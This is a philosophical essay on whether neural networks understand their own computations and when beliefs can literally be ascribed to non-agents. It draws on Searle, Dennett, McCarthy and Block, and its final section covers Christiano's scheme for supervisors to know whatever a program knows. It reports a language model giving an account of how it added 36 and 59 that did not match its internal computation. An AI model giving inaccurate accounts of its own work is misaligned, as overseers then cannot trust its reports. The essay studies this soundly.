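# Whether neural networks understand their own computations, and what it means to ascribe knowledge to things that are not agents

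## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

An intentional attribution describes something as believing, wanting, knowing or understanding. People describe one another this way all the time, and they do it almost as freely with things that are not people: the thermostat thinks it is cold, bacteria know how to digest milk sugar, the chatbot understood the question. Some of these are surely as-if attributions, which are vivid or useful but not true, like saying that water "wants" to run downhill. Philosophers of mind disagree about which attributions are literally true, and about what a thing would have to be like for one to be literally true of it.

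Neural networks, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have added a new question to this old one. Besides asking whether a network that does sums understands arithmetic, we can ask whether it understands how it does them. Experimenters can partly test the second question by asking the network to explain how it reached an answer, then examining its computations to see whether the explanation is right.

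### Three cases

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", brought the thermostat into the debate. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered a simple thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand thermostats and that he was being partly provocative. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, called the claim his all-time favourite among exaggerations on behalf of the computer.

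The bacterium *Escherichia coli* carries genes for the enzymes that break down lactose, the sugar in milk. A molecular switch on its DNA, produced by natural selection rather than by an engineer, keeps those genes mostly off until lactose is present. One might say that the genes know how to digest lactose, and also that they know when lactose is there. The first claim ascribes a skill and the second ascribes knowledge of a fact, so an argument for one need not support the other.

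Unlike thermostats and genes, a language model can describe how it works, but its description may not match its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But the researchers had traced the network's internal steps and found that it estimated the rough total and, in parallel, calculated the last digit exactly.

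### Intentionality

Unlike bricks, beliefs are about things. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as "aboutness". For example, a belief that today is rainy is about today's weather. Sentences, maps and pictures are also about things.

Intentionality has little to do with doing things intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere*, with the idea of a mind aimed at its objects as a bow aims an arrow. Intending to take an umbrella has intentionality, but so do believing that it is raining, fearing that it will rain and remembering that it rained, none of which is an intention to do anything. Saying that a state of a thermostat is about the room's temperature therefore doesn't mean that the thermostat acts on purpose.

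Aboutness differs from ordinary physical relations. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both exist, but someone can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not. A belief can also be about the weather and get the weather wrong. Ordinary physical relations can't be mistaken in this way, so one rough test of whether a state represents something is whether it could *mis*represent it.

### A ladder of claims

When someone says that a machine "understands", they may be making any of several claims, some much stronger than others. Applied to the three cases, in rising order of strength, the claims look like this:

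| The claim | Thermostat | Lactose genes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It computes or responds | The heat comes on when the room cools | The cell makes the enzymes when lactose arrives | The output is 95 |
| It represents | A state of the device means "too cold" | A state of the switch means "lactose is present" | Internal states stand for the two numbers and for features of their sum |
| It knows | It is right, and not by luck, that the room is too cold | It knows how to digest lactose, or that lactose is present | It knows that 36 + 59 = 95 |
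| It understands the subject matter | It grasps what cold is and what heating does about it | It grasps what lactose is and why digesting it helps | It grasps addition, and why the answer is 95 |
| It understands how it does this itself | It grasps how its own sensor works the furnace | It grasps how its own switch works | It grasps the steps by which it reached 95 |

None of these guarantees the one below it in the table.

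Many things respond to their surroundings without representing them. Ice melts in a warm room, but nobody would call the puddle a true or false claim about the temperature. Complexity is not enough for representation either. McCarthy noted that cars are more complicated than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs to them. Engineers use "represent" more loosely than philosophers do, for an internal state that tracks something and that later steps use. There is a good case that language models have representations in this sense. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers and handles questions such as which month falls six months after August. Whether such a state also has content in the philosopher's sense depends on what one thinks content requires.

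Representing something is not enough for knowing it. A thermostat with a lamp under it will register "too hot" in a freezing room, and laboratory workers routinely turn on the lactose switch with a molecule that resembles lactose but that the cell cannot digest. If these states represent anything, they misrepresent it, and nobody can know what is false. Being right by accident isn't enough either. A stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day, and a program that printed two-digit numbers at random would sometimes print 95.

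A child who has memorized that 36 + 59 is 95 knows the answer but may not be able to work out 36 + 60. Understanding a subject seems to require some grasp of how its facts are connected, which is presumably why understanding comes in degrees while knowledge of a single fact does not, or not obviously. McCarthy drew this distinction for his thermostat. He wrote that it believes the room is too cold, but that there is no need to say it understands the concept of "too cold", since the internal structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its". The language model is harder to classify. Lindsey and colleagues found that a component active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active when it predicts the next entry in a table of astronomical measurements, or the year of a journal volume from its number. This is more than rote recall of one sum, but it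 will not persuade someone who thinks understanding requires more than flexible, reusable computation.

The last gap, between understanding a subject and understanding how one handles it, is the most familiar from human life. Native English speakers say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", but few can state the rule. People recognise a friend's face easily, but almost nobody can say how they do it. So the model may still understand addition even if its explanation about carrying the 1 is wrong. A correct explanation would not prove understanding either, because a program could print an accurate description of its own method that someone else had written.

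Claims about a system's relation to itself also vary in strength. McCarthy counted a machine as introspecting once it has beliefs about its own mental state. His thermostat has none, since it does not believe that it believes the room is too cold. When a controller in his home heating system failed to shut off the hot water because a valve had stuck, McCarthy saw no reason to ascribe to the system the knowledge that it couldn't shut the water off. An operating system that regularly checks its own code for damage can detect some faults in itself, but it still understands nothing about how it works. A stronger claim is that a system has second-order representations, which are states that represent its other representations *as* representations, as when a person notices that they believe something. A network might have states like that, and even report them correctly, without grasping the process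 that produced its answer.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large calculation. It takes in a list of numbers that encode text or an image and transforms them in a series of steps called layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer combines its inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while people use the network. The activations are the temporary numbers that the layers compute from a particular input.

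A forward pass is one run through all the layers of a network. In a language model, each pass produces a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that processing an eleven-token sequence takes eleven passes through the same weights. Each pass can use stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, they count 64,000 separate links feeding into the prediction at the 101st token.

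An algorithm sets the network's weights during training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Any ability the network has to do sums comes from this process. Developers then continue the training on smaller and more carefully chosen material, which is called fine-tuning. They may supply example conversations, or have people or another model compare pairs of answers and then adjust the weights towards the kind of answer the judges preferred. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from these later stages. So does some of what it writes about itself, which is one reason to check those statements against the network's internal computations.

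### Whose understanding, and of what

"Nobody understands how these systems work" is a claim about researchers, but it is easily mistaken for one about the systems. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that its makers can inspect every one of its millions of weights after training. Yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. They suspected that the difficulty comes from the task itself. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but no one has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and a network that plays Go has to be about as complicated as what it has learned.

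There has been progress since. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) still conceded that the company does not understand how its models do most of what they do. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of networks, had moved from its long-standing aim of fully understanding their mechanisms towards coarser levels of description and safety work that should be useful sooner (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Others are more hopeful. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, according to a summary of its recent work by testingthewaters (2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). In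 one of Goodfire's tests, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9%.

All of that concerns what people understand about networks. A network could understand itself better or worse than people do. Engineers understand thermostats completely, but no thermostat has that understanding. Conversely, a network might one day report something true about its own workings that no researcher has found.

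Consciousness is a separate question. In the sense most of the debate concerns, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which defends ascribing some mental states to language models, treats beliefs and desires as comparatively undemanding and conscious experience as far more demanding. On that view, a network could believe things without feeling anything. Some philosophers reject this separation and hold that a state can really be about something only through consciousness. Even they can agree that "does it understand how it adds?" and "does it feel like anything to add?" are different questions.

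### What "it" refers to

Each of these questions refers to something that might know or understand. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects that asking whether "the AI" understands already assumes that the phrase picks out something unified enough to understand. This hardly matters for a thermostat, but it starts to matter for the bacterium, since the knower might be a gene, the whole cell or the lineage that selection has shaped. There are several quite different candidates for the knower in a language model.

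"It" might be the weights, which hold what the model learned in training. But the weights don't change during a conversation, and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different conversations. "It" might be a single forward pass, since that is where the computing happens, though a pass ends after producing one token. A third option is the conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Hardware is also an awkward candidate because one chat may pass through data centres in several states, while a single chip serves many chats at once. Finally, "it" might be the character that speaks, the helpful assistant who says "I". The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the lasting character as an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in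 *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that the character is real and has a mind, but that the user and model sustain it together, so the mind is not inside the model.

The choice of subject affects how we interpret the addition example. The passes that produced "95" were over before those that produced the story about carrying the 1 began. If the subject is a single forward pass, then different subjects did the addition and explained it, so the wrong explanation is not a failure of *self*-understanding. If the subject is the whole conversation, the same subject added correctly and then misdescribed how it did so. If the subject is the character, we can reasonably ask whether it ever did the addition.

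## Literal and as-if attribution in Searle and Dennett

The philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett argued for decades about what makes it true that a thing believes something. Searle held that a belief is a real state of the believer, which exists or doesn't regardless of how anyone describes it. Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a believer.

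### Thirst, a lawn and a French sentence

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three remarks. In the first, a speaker says that he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day. In the second, he says that his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. In the third, he says that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

When a man says he is thirsty, he attributes to himself what Searle called intrinsic intentionality. If the remark is true, he has a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. A French sentence also has meaning, but its intentionality is derived. It means what it does because French speakers use it that way, and the same string of letters might have meant something else, or nothing. Maps and portraits get their meaning from people in the same way. A lawn has no intentionality, but people describe it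 as if it were thirsty because it is in a condition in which a person would be. Searle put the thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and the carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the fuel mixture in the same class as the lawn.

Searle stipulated that "intrinsic" means the real thing, as opposed to a mere appearance of it or something that results from other people's uses. He denied that there was anything mysterious about it, and gave his own desire for a cold beer as an example.

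Searle's main argument for keeping as-if cases separate from literal ones is a reductio. Everything obeys laws of nature and so behaves with some regularity, and we can describe anything regular as following a rule or pursuing a goal. A dropped stone falls ½*gt*² in *t* seconds. We could say that it wants to reach the centre of the earth and follows this rule to get there. If there is no difference between wanting something and behaving as if one wanted it, then the stone has wants, and so does everything else. Searle also quoted a pharmacology article that called the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with "highly developed decision making ability". He doubted that anyone thinks there is no difference in principle between the gut brain and the brain.

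The argument shows that there has to be a line somewhere between stones and people, but not where it is. Searle's own criterion, that a state can have real intentionality only if it is or could become conscious, is controversial. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complained that his only argument for it is that he can't think of anything else that would separate real intentionality from the as-if kind. Dennett drew the line by asking what we gain from describing a thing as having intentional states.

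### The intentional stance

In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we work from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it works properly and predict it will do what it is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent.

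Dennett later spelled out the intentional stance as a procedure. First, we decide to treat the thing as rational. Then we work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

All three stances can be used to predict what a thermostat will do. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. From the physical stance, we predict that the strip will bend as it cools until it touches a contact and closes a circuit. From the design stance, we predict that a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a room at 17 will turn on the heat. From the intentional stance, we reason that it ought to believe that the room is too cold and that it wants the room to be OK, so it will turn on the heat. The intentional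 stance gives the same prediction as the design stance but requires more assumptions.

Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the voltages through the chips. Someone with the code could in principle work out the move by hand, but if the program examines millions of positions a second, this would take more than a lifetime. If its opponent leaves a queen where the program's bishop can take it for nothing, a child who plays chess could predict in a second that the program will take it, even if she has never seen the program before. She would reason that it ought to know where the pieces are and what the rules allow, and that it wants to win. Her prediction would be less precise in a quiet position with five reasonable moves, and wrong if the program had a bug, in which case someone would have to go back to the code.

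Dennett claimed that being a believer is nothing more than being predictable in this way, reliably and across a wide range of situations. He considered a case like Searle's stone in "True Believers" (1981), where he imagined someone saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put, so we learn nothing by attributing these beliefs and desires to it. Similarly, the formula for the stone's fall already gives its position at every moment, so saying that the stone "wants to get down" adds nothing.

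### Real patterns

This can make belief sound like a fiction we use because it is convenient. Dennett answered the charge in "Real Patterns" (1991) with an idea from the mathematics of information. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture is a row of five black squares with a few stray dots, it takes fewer bits to send a short description of the squares and a list of the exceptions. When 1% of the dots are wrong, there are nine exceptions, and locating each one takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. When half the dots are wrong at random, the squares have disappeared and no description is shorter than sending every dot.

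Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete listing, whether or not anybody has found that description. The squares in the first picture are therefore real, even though a creature with different eyes might miss them. He thought beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind. An attribution of belief is true when it captures a regularity in behaviour that we would miss, or could state only at much greater length, without it.

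In "True Believers" Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. He could have placed the same order by letter or from another phone, with quite different movements. The Martians would miss what these cases have in common, which is that he wants the shares and believes that this is a way to get them.

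Dennett's other example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their current state and how many of their eight neighbours are on. Some shapes, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and anyone who recognises one can predict where it will be without checking each cell. Mathematicians have shown that a big enough grid can contain a general-purpose computer, so it could also run a chess program. We could then predict roughly what an astronomical number of cells would do by working out the best chess move.

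John McCarthy had used the same game to make a similar point. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he imagined robots built out of Life cells that know both the rule of their world and its exact starting state. They could not predict the future by simulating it, because the simulation would run more slowly than the world does. McCarthy claimed without proof that a robot competing with others there would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them. If he is right, even agents who know all the physics of their world can need the intentional stance.

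On this account, whether an attribution is true depends on what other descriptions are available. "Closes the circuit below 19 degrees" is a short description of everything a thermostat does, so "believes that the room is cold" captures no extra regularity. The chess program has no such short description. Two observers might also find different patterns of belief in one person's behaviour, each with its own exceptions and about equally efficient. Dennett accepted that there would then be no further fact about what the person really believed.

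### The coin machine

Searle's supporters find that hard to accept because they think people surely believe one thing or the other. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) tries to counter this intuition with the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, which we might say means "this is a quarter". Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But only the intentions of the machine's makers and owners, and nothing in its mechanism, make it a quarter detector that sometimes errs rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that never does.

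Suppose the machine is moved to Panama with its insides unchanged. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same blanks as US quarters, and vending machines couldn't tell them apart. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and a US quarter is now a slug. If the machine got there by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing in particular.

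None of this bothers people who think machines have only derived intentionality. Dennett recalled that Jerry Fodor called the example irrelevant for that reason when Dennett first raised it. Dennett therefore added a second case, in which you want to see the 25th century and arrange to hibernate until 2401 inside a giant robot. To keep you alive, the robot must find energy, avoid danger, make alliances with rival robots and form its own plans, some of which will take decades. If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, since its purposes come from yours. But the biologist Richard Dawkins has described human beings as machines of this kind, which natural selection built to preserve genes. If the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, then ours is derived too, and a shopping list in someone's head has derived intentionality just as one on paper does.

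Dennett concluded that if what a state means depends on what it is for, and there is sometimes no fact about exactly what it is for, then there is sometimes no fact about exactly what it means. He imagined a man called Jones who is taken to a planet of "schmorses", animals that only a trained biologist could distinguish from horses. When Jones looks at one, he might wrongly think that he sees a horse or rightly think that he sees a schmorse. Dennett denied that there has to be a fact about which of these he thinks. He also concluded that we have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, just as the coin machine has none about what its state Q means.

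Searle's reply comes from his view of biological function. Hearts pump blood, but he thought that pumping is what a heart is *supposed* to do only relative to our interests. He wrote that any norms in a functional explanation come from us and "exist only from our point of view". On this view, the Pepsi franchise can give the coin machine a meaning because the people who run it want things, whereas natural selection has no wants and so can't provide a meaning. Dennett anticipated the objection and asked how the literal could depend on the metaphorical. He answered that selection favours traits for what they do, and that this is all the purpose anyone needs, whether or not anything represents that purpose.

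Searle seems right that one thing can derive its meaning from another only if the other has meaning. But it doesn't follow that Jones's thought is definitely about horses. Dennett remarked that a believer in determinate meaning must either appeal to what a state is for or go "Searle's introspective route" and declare that he can just tell from the inside what he means. Many people feel that they can tell. Whether that feeling is evidence of anything is much the same question as whether systems have privileged access to their own workings. Experiments can at least partly test for such access in neural networks.

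### McCarthy's criteria

McCarthy read Dennett's paper in draft and sided with him against Searle, but thought the coin machine was a misleading example. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared finding out what a machine believes to solving a cryptogram. A coded message could in principle decode into two completely different texts, but the chance of this is negligible when the key is much shorter than the message. He thought that most designed or evolved systems similarly have only one intentional interpretation, apart from minor details, and that other objects almost never have a nontrivial one.

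Dennett had made a similar point about the thermostat in "True Believers". A simple thermostat could regulate something other than a room's temperature, so its states are hardly about rooms. As we add sensors and skills, fewer interpretations fit, until only one does in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. So the two disagreed less than the letter suggests. The difference between horses and schmorses is presumably the kind of minor detail McCarthy was willing to leave open.

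McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also separates two standards that people tend to confuse. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An ascription can therefore be legitimate without being useful. McCarthy thought ascriptions were most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

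He then listed seven tests for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. They are looser than a definition, and he expected them to stay somewhat vague. His thermostat, with its three possible beliefs and its one goal, does as follows:

| What McCarthy looked for | The thermostat |
|---|---|
| The beliefs include obvious consequences of other beliefs | It does no reasoning |
| They change sensibly, through inference, messages or observation | They change with the temperature reading |
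| They are as consistent as possible | They are consistent |
| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | It calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold |
| What it asserts is among its beliefs, unless it has a reason to lie | It issues only commands |
| Where appropriate, it has beliefs about its own state of mind | It has none |
| No smaller set of beliefs explains as much | Three beliefs are enough |

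His last test addresses cases like the falling stone. If two sets of beliefs account equally well for everything an object does, and one set is contained in the other, we should prefer the smaller. For an object that never changes or acts, the smallest set is empty. The same reasoning suggests that a stone in free fall has no beliefs either, since the law of gravity already accounts for its motion.

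McCarthy's best defense of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was that the beliefs stay the same across all possible thermostats, while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. That is a pattern in Dennett's sense, but "turns on the heat when the room is too cold" captures it too. McCarthy's computer examples are more persuasive. Suppose a shared computer won't run a user's program. The system may believe that he has used up his quota, that he has just had a turn, or that the program needs an unavailable resource. A technician can often check these hypotheses with little knowledge of how the system works.

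Searle objected that as-if states can't explain anything, because they aren't real and have no causal powers. The objection is fair for the thirsty lawn but less so for the shared computer. If the computer wrongly "believes" that the user has exhausted his quota, its memory holds a record with the wrong number, and correcting the number fixes the fault. A technician who found no such record would stop saying the computer believed this.

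Dennett didn't always require a belief to be explicitly recorded in the system. In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978), he mentioned a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contained such a rule, and the tendency emerged from everything else the program did, but Dennett thought the remark could still be true and useful. McCarthy thought that the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, because they could not represent general claims. Dennett accepts a regularity in behaviour as enough for belief, while McCarthy also requires that the machine be able to represent what it believes. This difference matters a great deal for neural networks, because their behaviour is full of regularities that nobody programmed.

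### A machine that only looks things up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour could never be enough to make something intelligent. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of that length, perhaps by deciding each time how a particular aunt would reply. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought the machine was about as intelligent as a toaster. It only searches a list, whereas the man in Searle's Chinese room works through elaborate rules.

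No one could build it, because the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even if a person could type only a thousand different things at each turn, which is a huge underestimate, a 30-turn conversation would require about 10⁹⁰ entries, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A defender of the intentional stance can fairly reply that anything real that talks this well must work some other way, so the stance is a safe guide in practice. But Dennett's claim was about what belief *is*, so a counterexample to it can be imaginary.

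The machine passes his other test as well. The description "it answers as the aunt would" compresses an unimaginably long list into a few words, so the pattern is real. The machine also does well by McCarthy's criteria, because at every point in the conversation we can say what the aunt would believe, and those beliefs will be consistent, change sensibly and fit what the machine prints. But the programmers put the aunt's good sense into the list when they wrote it, and the machine adds only fast retrieval, much as a recording of a pianist contains a real musical pattern without being able to play.

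Most people take Block's example to show that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, though one could insist that the machine does have beliefs. If most people are right, the tracing of the sum 36 + 59 in the previous section is relevant to whether the network has beliefs. Researchers found that the network reuses some of its parts for many different sums and for other tasks, and Block's machine has no such parts.

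### Agents, devices and Bayes' rule

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the choice of stance into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), they described a "device" by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal, on the assumption that it does what best achieves the goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour:

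P(agent | behaviour) = P(agent) × P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(agent) × P(behaviour | agent) + P(device) × P(behaviour | device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is the average probability of the behaviour across all the goals an agent might have, weighted by how plausible each goal was before the behaviour was observed. P(behaviour | device) is the same kind of average over the rules a device might follow.

They tried this on objects moving around a simple grid. A smaller, invented example shows how it works. A dot moves one square at a time on a grid of 100 squares. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the 100 squares, each equally likely, and always takes the shortest route. If it is a device, it follows one of five equally likely rules: always move right, always left, always up, always down, or in a random direction each time. Before watching the dot move, we think agent and device are equally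 probable.

Suppose the dot moves right eight times and reaches the edge. Only one goal in a hundred fits this path, so its probability under the agent hypothesis is 0.01. One rule in five fits perfectly, so its probability under the device hypothesis is about 0.2. The probability that the dot is an agent is therefore 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or about 5%. The same reasoning applies to the thermostat and the stone. A goal fits what they do, but a simple rule fits as well, and their behavior is more probable under the device hypothesis.

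Now the grid has some walls. This time the dot takes eight steps, with several turns, along the only shortest route to a dead end. One goal still fits, so the agent hypothesis still scores 0.01. Of the devices, only the random one could have taken this path, with a probability of 1 in 4 for each step, or 1 in 65,536 for all eight. Averaged over the five rules, that is about 0.000003. The odds are now roughly 3,300 to 1 that the dot is an agent.

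The result depends heavily on which rules are on the list. If we add a sixth device that keeps the wall on its left, and this rule happens to produce the same path, the device hypothesis scores about 0.17 and the probability of an agent drops from over 99.9% to about 6%. To tell whether the system is following the wall or wants something, an observer would have to move the walls and watch again. Orseau and his co-authors called their definition of agency relative because it depends on what we compare the system with and on how probable we thought each hypothesis was beforehand.

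The calculation would classify Block's machine as an agent. It uses only the machine's behaviour, and a device with 10⁹⁰ separate entries is so complicated that any reasonable prior would make it extremely improbable.

### Beliefs without an agent

If Dennett is right, the intentional stance lets us say, and mean literally, that something believes or wants things wherever saying so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. The thermostat and the lactose switch don't qualify, because simple rules like "it turns on when lactose is present" already predict what they do. A chess program does qualify, as does a chatbot over at least some range. People predict a chatbot's answer to "what is 36 + 59?" by assuming it will be right, not by multiplying out its weights.

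Searle could accept all these predictions and still deny that the chatbot believes anything. We also learn very little from the stance about what has the beliefs. The same successful predictions might be about the network, the conversation or the character, and we would probably choose whichever behaved most consistently. And because anyone who adopts the stance starts by assuming that the system's beliefs are mostly true, they quickly move from ascribing belief to ascribing knowledge.

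As-if attribution is weakest on what a system understands about itself. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy distinguished between using a law of logic and believing it. Many programs of his day could apply the rule that if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. But they could not reason about their own use of the rule, which he thought was necessary for believing it. An observer may not be able to tell whether a system believes a rule or only uses it well until someone asks the system about the rule.

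Dennett expected the hibernation robot to have opinions about what its own internal states meant, and he called these opinions "probably the best evidence we can easily get". For the sum 36 + 59, better evidence was available. A rational agent with good access to its own states would have described the method it used, but the model described the one that children learn at school. We would predict exactly the same words whether we said that the model has a false belief about how it added, or that it has no belief on the subject and was repeating what people usually write when asked how they add.

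## Ascribing beliefs to any computation, and what keeps this from being empty

Dennett and McCarthy wanted to know which ascriptions of belief are true. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, found a use for such ascriptions that doesn't depend on the answer. He was thinking about how people, with help from AI systems, could supervise a program that may know things they don't. Supervision fails if the program knows about a flaw in its plan and the supervisor doesn't, so the supervisor should know whatever the program knows. To state this requirement in *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) had to say what an arbitrary program believes.

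### Every reasonable ascription at once

Christiano listed several methods for ascribing beliefs to a program. We can put questions to it in some code and treat its answers as its beliefs, or look for beliefs that would explain the answers. We can also assume it has a goal and work out what it must believe. A chess program's moves might show that it believes black wins a certain line, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (turns). Or we can ask how its output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for the number 113,327, and would have printed 0 had that number been composite, we might say it knows that the number is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this last method precise, since 113,327 could not have been composite. We can also apply any of these methods to one part of a program, or to its behaviour in one setting, so we could ascribe two sets of beliefs to a system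 that answers differently in Spanish and English.

These methods disagree with one another. If we assume a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves what it believes about chess, but if we assume it is trying to play like a human, we infer what it believes about humans. Christiano didn't choose between the methods, and he declined to claim that there is a single answer even to what a human "really" believes. He required the supervisor to be better informed than the program under *every* reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the program. He had no definition of "reasonable", which he called the biggest gap in his account, but he meant to exclude methods that do the difficult computation themselves when ascribing beliefs.

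He also needed to say what "better informed" means. It can't mean being more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact makes people less accurate about some things. A forecaster who sees clouds will raise the chance of rain, and some cloudy days stay dry. Christiano's definition relies on the opinion of a judge, who might be one of the engineers who built the system. Let 𝔼 be the judge's expectations, 𝔼¹ the supervisor's, and 𝔼² the ones we have ascribed to the program. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼², in the judge's eyes, if

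𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ. X could be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. Φ is whatever the judge has learned about the other two sets of expectations. The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning this, and the right side is what the judge then expects the supervisor's estimate to be. Dominance requires the two to be equal, so the judge always defers to the supervisor. If the judge hears that the supervisor puts the chance of rain at 70% and the program puts it at 20%, the judge should say 70%. If the program's 20% would pull the judge down to 60%, the judge must think that the program has noticed something the supervisor missed.

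Under this definition, if the judge has just thought of a random number, the supervisor has to know that number too, or the judge won't defer on questions about it. Christiano accepted this drawback and hoped that someone would find a better definition.

One of his examples shows how a supervisor could learn what a program knows. A developer searches through many simple programs and keeps one that has answered past questions well. The program deduces its answers from a few axioms, including that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. When Bob's eyes twitch during a new hand of poker, the program deduces that he is bluffing. We can ascribe this belief to the program, and its record gives us some reason to trust the belief.

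A supervisor who has never thought about Bob's eyes can still study the program's record. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the program was right about all 20 past hands, and that it would be right 90% of the time if the axiom were true and 50% of the time if the program were guessing. The record is then (0.9 ÷ 0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000, times as probable if the axiom is true. A supervisor who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the axiom would now have odds of about 127 to 1 in favour. The supervisor can then repeat the program's deduction about the new hand. Christiano was more worried about programs that work well but reason in ways alien to us. With those, the supervisor would first have to discover what the program's internal states correspond to in the world.

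### Does an adding machine believe in addition?

A commenter on Christiano's post asked for a simple algorithm that has a belief. Another suggested that quicksort, a method of sorting lists, believes that 5 is less than 6. The first commenter then asked whether an algorithm that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEGs has a belief about which format is better.

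Christiano replied that he didn't assume there is a fact of the matter about what an algorithm believes. We can say that the adding algorithm has beliefs about addition, about what pleases God, or about which triples of numbers are beautiful. None of these makes the supervisor's job harder. The judge has no reason to think the algorithm is right about God, so its opinion won't change the judge's mind, and the supervisor can ignore it. A program is hard to dominate only if some of its computation makes its beliefs accurate.

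Fixing these ascriptions in advance matters because we could otherwise ascribe to the adding algorithm the belief that it will rain on exactly the days when it does. The algorithm would then be a perfect weather forecaster and no supervisor could match it, although all the knowledge would have come from us. Christiano would call this ascription unreasonable, but he had no general way to exclude such cases because he had not defined "reasonable".

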